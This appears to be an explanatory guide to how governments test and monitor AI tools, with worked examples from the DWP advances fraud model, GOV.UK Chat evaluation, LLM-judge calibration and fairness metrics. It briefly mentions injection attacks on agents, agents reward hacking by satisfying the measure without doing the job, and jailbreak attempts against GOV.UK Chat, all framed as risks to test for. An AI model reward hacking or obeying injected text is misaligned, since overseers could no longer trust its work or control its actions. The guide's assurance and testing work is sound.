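# How governments test and monitor their AI tools: bias checks, model monitoring and red teaming

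## What technical assurance of government AI is

Technical assurance is evidence from tests, measurements and reviews that an AI system works as intended and within accepted risk. Government departments need such evidence for a growing range of tools. The National Audit Office (NAO) audits public spending in the UK, and the NAO's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists examples that run from flagging suspect claims and recognising faces at passport gates to summarising meetings and rewriting old computer code. A mistake in the last of these costs a programmer some time. A mistake in the first can hold up money that somebody needs for rent, and that person may never learn that software had a part in it. ("Department" here covers any ministry, agency or other public body that runs an AI system.)

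### One request for an advance

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot manage until the first payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. A few requests come from fraudsters who misstate their circumstances, so the department scores requests with a machine learning model before it pays.

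DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, describes a "supervised binary classifier". The department trained the model on past requests whose outcomes it knew, and the model now estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Errors can enter in two ways. Some past decisions may have been wrong, and the model will learn to reproduce them; rereading a sample of the old files would catch that. The live data may also be faulty. The Universal Credit system sends the claim to the model automatically, and an empty field or a misread date can make the score wrong even if the model is sound. Only testing the two systems together would find this fault.

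The model then flags claimants who score above a threshold, as Counsel's *Good decision making* explains, and staff review those cases. A request below the threshold normally goes through the same day unless another fraud control stops it. If that request was fraudulent, staff would ordinarily have no reason to look at it again. The DWP therefore also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

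A caseworker reviews the available information on each flagged request and approves or declines it, without seeing the score or knowing that a model flagged the request. Low-risk control cases arrive in the same stream. These measures protect the claimant from prejudice and make the later statistics more reliable. A caseworker who knew the score might decline a request partly because of it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

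Flagged requests that succeed take one day longer at the median. If a request fails, the claimant can ask again or appeal through the standard process, as there is no separate one for the model. Successful appeals could reveal a pattern of bad flags only if somebody joined the appeal records to the model's records. The last check is periodic, and the DWP retrains the model if its performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups.

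The DWP told Parliament in a letter that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests behind such figures because the public record omits the model's architecture, its training data and how often the department uses it, under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP is now also testing AI to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

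### Testing, evaluation and assurance

The damaged date and the badly trained model are different faults, and the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of test specialists from several departments, has separate words for the work of finding them. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the framework that the community published, uses these definitions:

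- **Testing** checks the whole AI-enabled system, including its infrastructure, data flows, user interface and connections to other software.
- **Evaluation** looks at the model inside the system and asks how well it meets agreed standards of quality, such as accuracy and fairness.
- **Assurance** is the confidence that people can draw from the two together.

For the advances model, testing includes sending a claim with an empty field through the live connection, and evaluation includes comparing scores with known outcomes. A senior official needs assurance before agreeing to let the model keep running.

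Usage varies a little. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and uses "evaluating" broadly to mean weighing up risks and impacts. Communicating is easy to neglect, but a result that never leaves the data science team gives nobody else confidence. The guidance also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT. It includes the wider setting in which people use the system as something to assure, which would cover how a caseworker uses it.

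### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Boban illustrates conventional testing with a benefit open to people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. The tester tries a claimant who meets both conditions, claimants who fail only one, a claimant who fails both, and a claimant with an income of exactly £20,000. If the program handles all of these correctly, it will keep doing so until a programmer edits it.

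*How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post by the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), points out that systems that have learned from data behave probabilistically and can change over time. A risk model will get some cases wrong even when nothing has broken, and a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Testing such a system therefore produces a rate with a margin of error. If a chatbot answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, its true success rate on questions of that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A department that needs a narrower range has to ask more questions.

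After testing, fraudsters also try new tactics and the mix of claimants changes. A model may gradually become less accurate as the population stops resembling its training data, which is usually called drift.

A language model that a department rents through a cloud service may behave differently after the supplier releases a new version, even though the department has not changed its own code. Boban's framework calls for a retest after new data, a new model release or any change in the chain of software around the model. This depends on somebody noticing the change, but the NAO observes that suppliers now build AI into mainstream office products as background functionality, where users may not see it at all.

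Even an honest, recent test result may not apply in another setting. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, argues that prospective users need to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies to their own setting, because the same system may be used there with different data and different degrees of human oversight. The measurement science behind this is unfinished, and in September and early October 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement, collected evidence on which AI testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should take up first.

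### Four kinds of system

What a tester should worry about depends on the machinery. Boban's framework distinguishes four types, and departments run all of them.

**Rule-based systems** follow logic written by a person. Testers can check every rule, but the system can still do great harm if its input data is wrong. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, matched claimants against Home Office travel records to find people who had moved abroad. NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) counts 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, which began in August 2025. More than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning, or roughly one for every three enquiries, according to NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Some of the travel records were for bookings nobody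 had used, including one for a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC had also stopped cross-checking the travel records against tax data, which could have shown that a parent was still in the UK, according to BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The matching logic would probably have passed a test on its own, so trying the match on a few hundred families and phoning them would have been more informative.

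**Risk-scoring models** give each case a number, and staff look at the cases with high numbers. The advances model is one. Another DWP model searches claimants' messages to their case managers for signs of danger. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the software looks for listed words and phrases, multiplies each by a weight, and marks the message urgent if the result passes a threshold. DWP's official record, *Urgent Journal Messages*, describes the model as a way to help staff answer urgent messages sooner. Such models flag some people wrongly and miss others they should flag, and they may make these errors more often for some groups than for others. For example, a claimant in crisis who uses none of the listed words or phrases gets no flag. Face-matching software works in a broadly similar way, with a similarity score in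 place of a risk score.

**Generative tools** write text. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, is an experiment in helping people find answers among the government website's 700,000 pages. The typical failure is hallucination, a fluent but false statement. The UK government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell departments to monitor for hallucination, drift and bias. Generative tools may also produce offensive text, or reveal confidential information in response to a cleverly worded request. Testers cannot list every possible output in advance, so they have to sample outputs and often need people to judge them.

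**Agentic systems** take actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) defines them as systems that pursue specific goals autonomously with minimal human supervision. The UK government's *AI Insights* gives the everyday example of assistants in office software that manage spreadsheets and meeting schedules. Failures can still be serious, because a wrong step may already have taken effect by the time a person sees it. DTA's *Agentic AI addendum* warns that weak control over an agent's tools raises the risk of injection attacks, in which somebody plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. When several agents work together, one can make a mistake that the others copy or accept, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) calls this conformity bias. Boban adds reward hacking, where an agent satisfies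 the measure of success without doing the job. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends narrow internal tasks, limited permissions and a public servant who makes the final decision.

### Counting the errors

Evaluation of any system that sorts cases into two groups starts with a confusion matrix, a table that compares what the model predicted with what turned out to be true. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 requests for an advance, of which 200 are fraudulent.

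| | Model flags the request | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest | 380 | 9,420 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from it.

- **Recall** is the share of truly positive cases that the system finds: 120 ÷ 200 = 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be right: 120 ÷ 500 = 24%. (The DWP's fairness assessment uses the name "true discovery rate".)
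- **False positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags: 380 ÷ 9,800 = 3.9%.

The model flags three honest people for every fraudster it finds, even with a false positive rate under 4%, because honest people far outnumber fraudsters. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because a model that never flagged anybody would get 98% of requests right, while this one gets 95.4%.

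Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the department lowered it until the model flagged 1,000 requests and caught 150 of the frauds, recall would rise to 75%, precision would fall to 15%, and the number of honest people flagged would rise from 380 to 850. Testing cannot settle whether that change is worthwhile. A department might reasonably accept many false alarms when looking for urgent messages, because missing one could mean that someone comes to harm. Accepting many is harder to justify when each false alarm delays a payment.

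The right-hand side of the matrix is hard to fill in because staff do not normally investigate requests that the model did not flag. The random sample makes it possible to estimate how many frauds the model missed. Suppose caseworkers check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged requests and find four frauds. That suggests 76 missed frauds in total and a recall of 61%, close to the true figure. But because the estimate rests on only four cases, sampling error alone means that recall could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 85%. Precision is much easier to estimate, which may be why departments can speak about it with more confidence.

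The DWP counts a flag as "true" if a caseworker then declined the request, so any mistakes by caseworkers make the model's score less accurate.

### Who does what

The delivery team, which builds or buys the system and runs it day to day, has the first responsibility for assurance. It carries out most of the tests, and a senior responsible owner uses the evidence from them to decide whether to launch. The NAO's guide states that each department is accountable for assurance within its own organisation.

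The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), writes the common guidance for government departments. It also runs the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the scheme under which the DWP published its record of the advances model. The service's *Guidance for AI adoption* set out plans for an advisory panel on responsible AI and new advice on buying AI, both due in spring 2026. Departments may adapt the testing community's framework or use only parts of it.

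Outside testers supply skills that a department lacks, or independence from the people who want the project to succeed. The 2024 guidance on assurance makes the UK Accreditation Service responsible for confirming that firms that test and certify are competent and impartial. It also says agreed technical standards are essential, because "without standards we have advice, not assurance". DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a policy paper on developing the market for these services, which is still young. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

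Auditors usually examine a project after launch, though a department's own audit and risk assurance committee can question it beforehand. The NAO examined HMRC's travel-data scheme after the wrongful suspensions and published its findings in June 2026, after a second rollout had begun under tighter control. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), welcomed the report in a letter to the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons. An audit of this kind can improve the next attempt, but this one came too late to help the parents affected by the first rollout.

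Regulators check systems against particular bodies of law. The Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection, and the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of EU citizens who settled in the UK before Brexit took full effect. IMA (2026) reviewed the advances model, discussed the fairness assessment with the DWP, and drew on work by the NAO and the Information Commissioner. Several bodies have looked at this model, but some of their scrutiny relies on statistics the DWP compiled itself, so the number of reviewers doesn't show how many independent measurements there are.

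This testing differs from the work that government AI institutes are best known for. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to identify risks from the most advanced AI, including models that private companies build for worldwide use. It is mainly concerned with whether these models have dangerous capabilities. That work would not show whether the DWP's fraud classifier treats older claimants fairly, or whether a summarising tool leaves out the most important fact in a case file. The two kinds of testing do share some software, since Boban's framework refers departments that want to evaluate a language model to Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software.

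## Testing before launch

A test result is easier to trust when the team decided beforehand what would count as a pass, so the UK's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, starts at the planning stage. According to CDDO, the testing community developed the framework from a workshop in March 2025 and released a beta version that June.

The framework has 11 principles. Teams should test in conditions close to real use, examine the data a model learned from, and retest after any change. If a system has some autonomy, they should check how it behaves when left unattended for a long time. They should look for unexpected failures and check that the system fails safely. They should measure speed and stability under load as well as accuracy, and include ethical risks, such as a chatbot producing something offensive, as scenarios in the test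 plan. They should also check whether outputs make sense as well as whether they are correct. Testing should begin early, and its depth should depend on how much harm an error could do. This last principle probably has the largest practical effect, because an assistant that corrects typos can pass with light checks, while a system that helps settle somebody's legal rights may need an external audit.

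### From the plan to a trained model

The framework divides a project into seven phases, and the last is monitoring after launch. Suppose a department wants a model like the DWP's to score requests for an advance. During planning and design, the team lists the risks in a register, writes an assessment of the likely effects on the public and notes which laws apply. It also sets a maximum error rate and targets for precision, recall and response time. Nobody should change these numbers later without disclosing it.

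The team then collects and prepares the data. It counts missing fields, checks a sample of past decisions by hand, and compares the mix of people in the data with the people the model will serve. It also looks for situations the data barely covers. If there are almost no requests from people who have just left prison, for example, the team can add synthetic cases or record the gap as a known limitation. The evidence from this phase consists of data quality measures and a factsheet on where the data came from and what the team filtered out.

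In the development phase, the team trains candidate models and tests them on validation data, which are cases not used in training. Boban's framework gives the example of a model that gets 99% of its training cases right but only 85% of the validation cases. Such a model has probably memorised its examples, which is called overfitting. Teams can also split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If the five scores are close together, the result doesn't depend much on how the data was split. The phase should produce a candidate model, its validation scores, a first comparison between groups, and a description of the model's inputs and structure.

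### Data the model has never seen

A team will usually try several models and thresholds and keep whichever scores best on the validation data. The winner is probably good, but chance has probably raised its score. Suppose twenty versions would each find 60% of frauds in the long run, and the team tests each on a separate sample of 200 frauds. The best score will typically be about 66%. The team therefore needs separate held-out test data, which nobody uses until the model and threshold are final. If the team sees the result, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same cases, the new score will be too high.

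For a fraud model, it makes sense to hold out the most recent months of data for testing, because after launch the model will always score requests newer than its training data. The team also has to remove anything staff added to the file after the original decision. For example, a field recording a referral to investigators would greatly inflate the test score but would be empty when a live request arrives.

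Measuring recall takes more data than people tend to expect. In the invented example in the previous section, the model found 120 of the 200 frauds among 10,000 requests. Its recall of 60% has a margin of about seven percentage points either way, because recall is calculated from the 200 frauds alone. If the target was a recall of at least 60%, this test cannot show that the model meets it. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 frauds, and therefore about 50,000 requests with known outcomes. A department without that many can still launch, but the test report should give the range so that the senior responsible owner knows how weak the evidence is.

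The framework also suggests metamorphic tests, in which a tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays much the same. Its example is making a medical image 5% brighter. For an advance request, the tester might put the address in capital letters.

### The nine test modules

In the fourth phase, the team verifies that the system meets its specification and validates that it suits its intended use. A system can meet its specification and still be useless to caseworkers. The framework groups the tests into nine modules, and the team chooses among them based on the type of system and the risk. The examples in this table are illustrative.

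| Module | Risk-scoring model | Generative tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Submit an impossible date of birth | Check that the tool draws on current guidance |
| Functionality | Compare scores with known outcomes | Compare answers with agreed facts |
| Bias and fairness | Compare error rates between groups | Compare answers to users from different groups |
| Explainability and transparency | Find out which inputs raised a score | Check that the cited page supports the answer |
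| Robustness and adversarial testing | Alter a trivial detail | Try to provoke a harmful answer |
| Performance and efficiency | Time the scoring at peak demand | Time the answers at peak demand |
| System and integration | Follow a claim to the caseworker's screen | Follow a question from the app to the reply |
| User acceptance and ethical review | Watch caseworkers handle flagged cases | Watch people act on the answers |
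| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Watch the share of cases flagged | Watch the quality of answers |

Only the last module applies mainly after launch. The others produce a list of defects by severity, feedback from trial users, a measure of how many planned scenarios the team has tested, and a scorecard with a result for each quality.

UK departments can treat most of this as advice, but the Australian Government's *Statement 30* requires agencies to test a system with a diverse group of end users in realistic scenarios. It only recommends running an old and a new version side by side on historical data. The Australian Government's *Statement 27* covers checking whether the system records its own errors and who changed what. Without those records, a later investigation may have little evidence.

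In the UK framework's example scorecards, one system passes because no disparity between groups exceeds 3%, while an imagined yearly audit accepts differences within 2%. These figures illustrate how a team might write up a result, and the framework sets no general pass mark for fairness or accuracy. A single number would be hard to defend. In another example, a model misses 5% of true cases in one group and 9% in another, a gap of only four percentage points, but true cases in the second group are 80% more likely to be missed. The framework leaves the judgement to the department. Technical staff should review the results with policy and legal colleagues, and somebody should sign off any remaining disparity and give the reason.

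### Stopping the system

The fifth phase, operational readiness, centres on an operational acceptance test. For ordinary software this means trying out the alerts, the backup systems, the access permissions and the audit log. For AI, the framework adds ways for people to intervene:

- **Manual override:** staff can replace the system's output with their own decision. The test should confirm that the system records each override, since the department will otherwise have no way to calculate how often staff disagree with it.
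- **Emergency stop:** staff can disable the system completely. The measure is the mean time to shutdown, counted from the moment somebody starts the process.
- **Fallback:** the service continues in a reduced form or by hand.
- **Reversal:** the system keeps versions of its decisions so that staff can undo them.

Departments should rehearse the fallback before launch. In the invented example, the model flags 500 of 10,000 requests. If staff switch it off, the department must either send all 10,000 to caseworkers, which is twenty times the usual number, or make the payments without this check. It should choose between the two before launch and test whether that choice is workable. Reversing a model's errors can also take far longer than switching it off. A department might disable a faulty model in two minutes and then need weeks to restore the payments it had stopped.

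### The launch decision

Deployment is the sixth phase. The team runs a smoke test, a quick check in the live environment that a case can move from the application form to the final notification. It measures response times under load, archives the exact version of the model and confirms that the monitoring alerts work. It also publishes the transparency record if one is required.

By this point the senior responsible owner or governance board should have a test report that recommends proceeding, proceeding with conditions or doing more work. The framework calls for a written record of the approval. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) tells departments to test a product fully before deployment, and to exercise human control at other stages when a person cannot review each output in real time, as with a chatbot. The launch decision therefore matters more for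 a chatbot than for a model whose flags go to a caseworker.

The people who want to launch a system may also write the test plan, run the tests and draft the recommendation, which is a weakness of this process. For systems whose decisions have legal or safety consequences, CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* addresses this with independent assurance, an external audit and a gradual release with a kill switch.

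### Testing a tool that writes

A fraud model's flag eventually meets a caseworker's decision, which gives the tester something to compare it with. A written answer has no such label, so the team has to create one. GOV.UK Chat shows how. The chatbot first searches official guidance for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria:

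- groundedness, meaning that the answer sticks to the guidance the search found
- relevance and answer rate, which includes handling out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability, or consistent answers
- reputational safety, which covers inappropriate or inaccurate output

Accuracy and completeness need separate scores because an answer about free childcare might contain only true sentences and still omit the income limit that makes the parent who asked ineligible. The team wanted each new version to score better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others.

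The automated tests use reference questions for which the team already knows the right answer or source, so testers can check the search and the writing model separately. If the search never found the relevant page, the team should fix the search, because a better writing model will not help much. If the search found the page but the answer contradicted it, the problem is in the writing.

Scoring the text itself is harder. The cross-government framework mentions BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. They are easy to run, but a wrong answer can score well because "you can claim" and "you cannot claim" share most of their words. Teams therefore also ask experts to grade answers for meaning. Experts are slow, so a second language model often does most of the marking. It receives the question, the answer, the official text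 and a marking guide, and returns a grade. The GOV.UK Chat team uses a model this way, while content designers and specialists from other departments review outputs and conversation logs.

Refusals need their own test, because a chatbot that declines every difficult question will rarely give a wrong answer. In a Singapore case study of a question-answering tool, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) included the refusal rate among its baseline measures, and people then checked whether each refusal was valid. The testers also compared the tool's citations with known correct ones.

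A tool's answer to the same question can also vary from one run to the next, so two neighbours with the same problem could receive different advice. A tool with a 90% chance of answering a particular question correctly each time has only a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row. Testers can measure this variation by repeating each question, but asking 100 questions five times is not the same as asking 500 different questions, because only new questions can show how the tool handles topics the team has not tried.

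Outsiders can run some of these tests too. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of how well language models answer questions about UK government information. A department can use it to compare models before choosing one. Later models may be trained on the published questions, though, so it would be sensible to test with some unpublished questions too.

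### Checking the graders

Graders can be wrong, so a team can have two experts grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks. If the experts often disagree, the marking guide is probably vague. They settle the disputed cases, rewrite the guide and try again. The team then checks the model judge against the agreed grades.

A high rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose experts and a model judge both grade 200 answers (the figures are invented):

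| | Judge passes the answer | Judge fails the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it accurate | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Experts call it inaccurate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 184 answers, or 92%. But it passes half of the bad answers, and a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts on 90%. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone would produce 83.6% agreement here, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.51.

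The same table lets the team correct the judge's later scores. The judge passes 96.7% of accurate answers and 50% of inaccurate ones. If it passes 88% of a new batch, the estimated true accuracy is (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (0.967 − 0.50), or about 81%. This estimate is shaky because the 50% comes from only 20 inaccurate answers. The real rate could plausibly be 30% or 70%, which would put the true accuracy at 87% or 67%. A better check would include many more inaccurate answers, some of which the team could write deliberately.

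Model judges have other tendencies worth testing for, such as giving higher marks to longer answers. A team should also repeat the comparison with experts whenever it changes the judge, because otherwise higher scores may come from the change in judge rather than a better chatbot. The Government Digital Service describes using both experts and a model judge for GOV.UK Chat but gives no figure for how often the two agree, so readers cannot tell how far off the automated scores might be.

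### How many trials are enough

The US Department of Defense (2025) accepts in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers rely on samples instead, so a tool that sometimes fails can still pass every test in the sample.

Suppose a tool has a true failure rate of *p*, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with 300 clean trials, set this chance to 5%:

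(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an AI tool completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, 300 trials in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so it is about 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

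The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful answer, during two public pilots. Its safeguards stopped all of them, but with 508 attempts, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170.

The result is encouraging, but it is better evidence about casual misuse than about a determined attacker. The calculation assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, but an attacker who fails can change tactics, and a skilled red team may try things that pilot users never thought of. The count of attempts could also be incomplete. If the team relied partly on the chatbot's own safeguards to spot attempts, any that went unnoticed would be missing from both the failures and the total.

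### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots found

The GOV.UK Chat team first tested the chatbot in three internal phases, with expert grading at each stage, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The team then let a dozen users try it before inviting 1,000. In that 2023 test, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. However, the Government Digital Service acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers did not reach the highest level of accuracy required for GOV.UK.

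Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version of the chatbot. Staff graded 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, and analysed 576 surveys. In the second, 641 people used the chatbot inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. Staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

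The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many of the failures covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer can still cost somebody money if it leaves out a deadline. The service also found that GOV.UK Chat scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, which many people would otherwise ask.

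If the 90% comes from the 1,338 reviewed answers, sampling error is less than two points either way. Mistakes by the graders could easily shift the figure by more than that. The chatbot also answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), and the other 21% get an inaccurate one or none.

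The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. In the app pilot, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but these percentages appear to come from 45 survey responses, which would make them 33 and 29 people. With a sample that small, the share who found it useful could be between about 59% and 84%. The 45 respondents were also only 7% of the people who had access, so they may not be typical.

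These scores are also close to the ones from 2023, when the answers were not yet accurate enough, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. Someone who asks about a benefit because they don't know the rules often can't tell whether the answer is right. The comparison is imperfect, because different people used different versions and slow answers may have lowered satisfaction. The average wait was 10.7 seconds, and people were happier when the team simulated faster replies.

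The service opened the chatbot to app users in May 2026, after what the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) calls "a period of careful testing". Its accounts of the pilots and the engineering do not include an accuracy target set in advance. Ninety per cent may well be good enough for a tool that links to its sources and warns users to check them, but an outsider cannot tell whether the team met a standard it had already set or chose one afterwards.

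### Redbox, Copilot and time saved

Tools for civil servants have mostly been evaluated differently. Redbox let staff at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) upload documents and then search, summarise or ask questions about them, according to the department's transparency record, *DBT: Redbox*. The formal trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025, but a month before it began, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) already described promising early outcomes from the first rollout.

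*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan. Staff would answer one survey before they got access and another afterwards, and would keep a diary for a week. The department would then use diaries and interviews with people who had used both tools to compare Redbox with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. It would support the comparison with a cost-effectiveness analysis.

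This before-and-after survey can show what staff use the tool for and whether it meets their expectations. It is less suited to measuring the tool's effect, because the results also reflect anything else that changed over the winter. It cannot measure accuracy, because an official who reads only the summary cannot know what it left out and may still rate it highly. Measuring accuracy would require comparing a sample of summaries with the original documents.

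The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation report, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), covers the tool's benefits and challenges and staff attitudes to AI. It came out on 28 September 2026, eighteen months after the trial ended, though staff may have seen the findings much earlier. By the time it was published, Redbox had become DBT Assist, which offered specialised tools such as a checker for submissions to ministers (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*), and a new department had replaced the Department for Business and Trade.

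Most of the figures from the Copilot trials describe how users felt. The UK Government reported that 82% of users in a cross-government trial would not want to go back to working without Copilot, and that they rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10. The Department for Work and Pensions ran a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day and that 73%, judging their own work, reported better outputs.

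The Department for Business and Trade went further with its own Copilot trial. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 30% to randomly selected staff and most of the rest to volunteers, and around 300 people agreed to let it analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Volunteers may have been keener than average. The main evidence was again a diary, which had a 32% response rate, though the department concluded from a statistical analysis that the responses could be considered representative.

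The department also compared how people did the same tasks with and without Copilot. Users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and to a higher standard, although they saved minimal time on emails. Excel data analysis went less well. Diary entries alone could easily have missed this, because someone who has quickly produced a plausible spreadsheet has little reason to record that it is wrong. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that the department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Staff also used the tool for some extra work they would not otherwise have done, including making images.

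## Measuring bias in a benefit fraud model

A fraud model can do well on average while making far more of its mistakes about one group of claimants than another. A bias check looks for differences between groups, either in a system's outputs or in how often it is wrong. The DWP has run several bias checks on its model for Universal Credit advances. The published figures are detailed enough to show how the measurements work and why people who accept the same numbers still disagree about what they mean.

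The DWP can compare groups by how often the model refers their requests to a caseworker and how often caseworkers then decline the referred requests.

### Referral disparity and outcome disparity

**Referral disparity** (called "risking disparity" in the DWP's 2025 assessment) is one group's referral rate divided by a comparator group's. If the model refers 3% of requests from one group and 2% from the comparator, the referral disparity is 1.5.

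**Outcome disparity** is one group's precision divided by the comparator's precision. Precision here means the share of a group's referred requests that caseworkers declined. If caseworkers decline 20% of the referred requests in one group and 25% in the comparator, the outcome disparity is 0.8.

A ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same rate. The DWP uses the group with the most requests as the comparator because this makes the estimates more robust, but it warns that the comparator is only a reference point and may have problems of its own. The method follows the Cabinet Office's 2020 guidance on ethnic disparities. The DWP publishes the ratios without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether a ratio of 1.5 means 3% against 2% or 30% against 20%.

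The DWP calls a result "good" when the two ratios are consistent, so that a group with more referrals also has more correct referrals. It does not expect every ratio to be 1, because it thinks the model should refer more requests where there is more fraud. If a group has more referrals but a smaller share of them are correct, the DWP sees that as a reason to look further and perhaps retrain the model.

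### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose a model scores 10,000 requests from each of two groups. The share of requests that are fraudulent, called the base rate, is 2% in group A and 4% in group B. The model has 50% recall and a 3% false positive rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 200 | 400 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Honest requests | 9,800 | 9,600 |
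| Honest requests flagged | 294 | 288 |
| Total flagged | 394 | 488 |
| Referral rate | 3.94% | 4.88% |
| Precision | 25% | 41% |

The model has the same error rates in both groups, flagging 3% of honest people and 50% of fraudsters. Yet it refers a larger share of group B's requests (a referral disparity of 1.24), and its flags on group B are much more likely to be right (an outcome disparity of 1.61).

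This is a matter of algebra. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

referral rate = *f* + *b*(*r* − *f*)

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If *r* and *f* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the referral rates can match only when *r* equals *f*, and a model that flags honest people as often as fraudsters is useless. For any model that catches some fraud, precision can match only when *f* is zero, so that no honest person is flagged. Even a perfect model, which meets that condition, would refer 2% of group A and 4% of group B. The measures therefore cannot all be equal at once when the base rates differ.

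A department could close one of the gaps by treating the groups differently, but this would open another. Suppose it could adjust the model freely and wanted equal referral rates, with recall still at 50%. Group B would then get 394 flags, 200 of them on fraudsters, and its false positive rate would fall to 2%. Honest people in group A would be about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. For equal precision instead, the department would have to flag 588 honest people in group B, a false positive rate of 6.1%, about double group A's.

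According to the DWP's annex, it is "currently unknown" whether an effective fraud model could keep its two disparities identical at all times. Part of the answer can be calculated from the example. Both ratios can equal 1 if the model flags 394 requests in each group and 100 of each 394 are fraudulent. The model would then find 50% of the fraud in group A but only 25% in group B.

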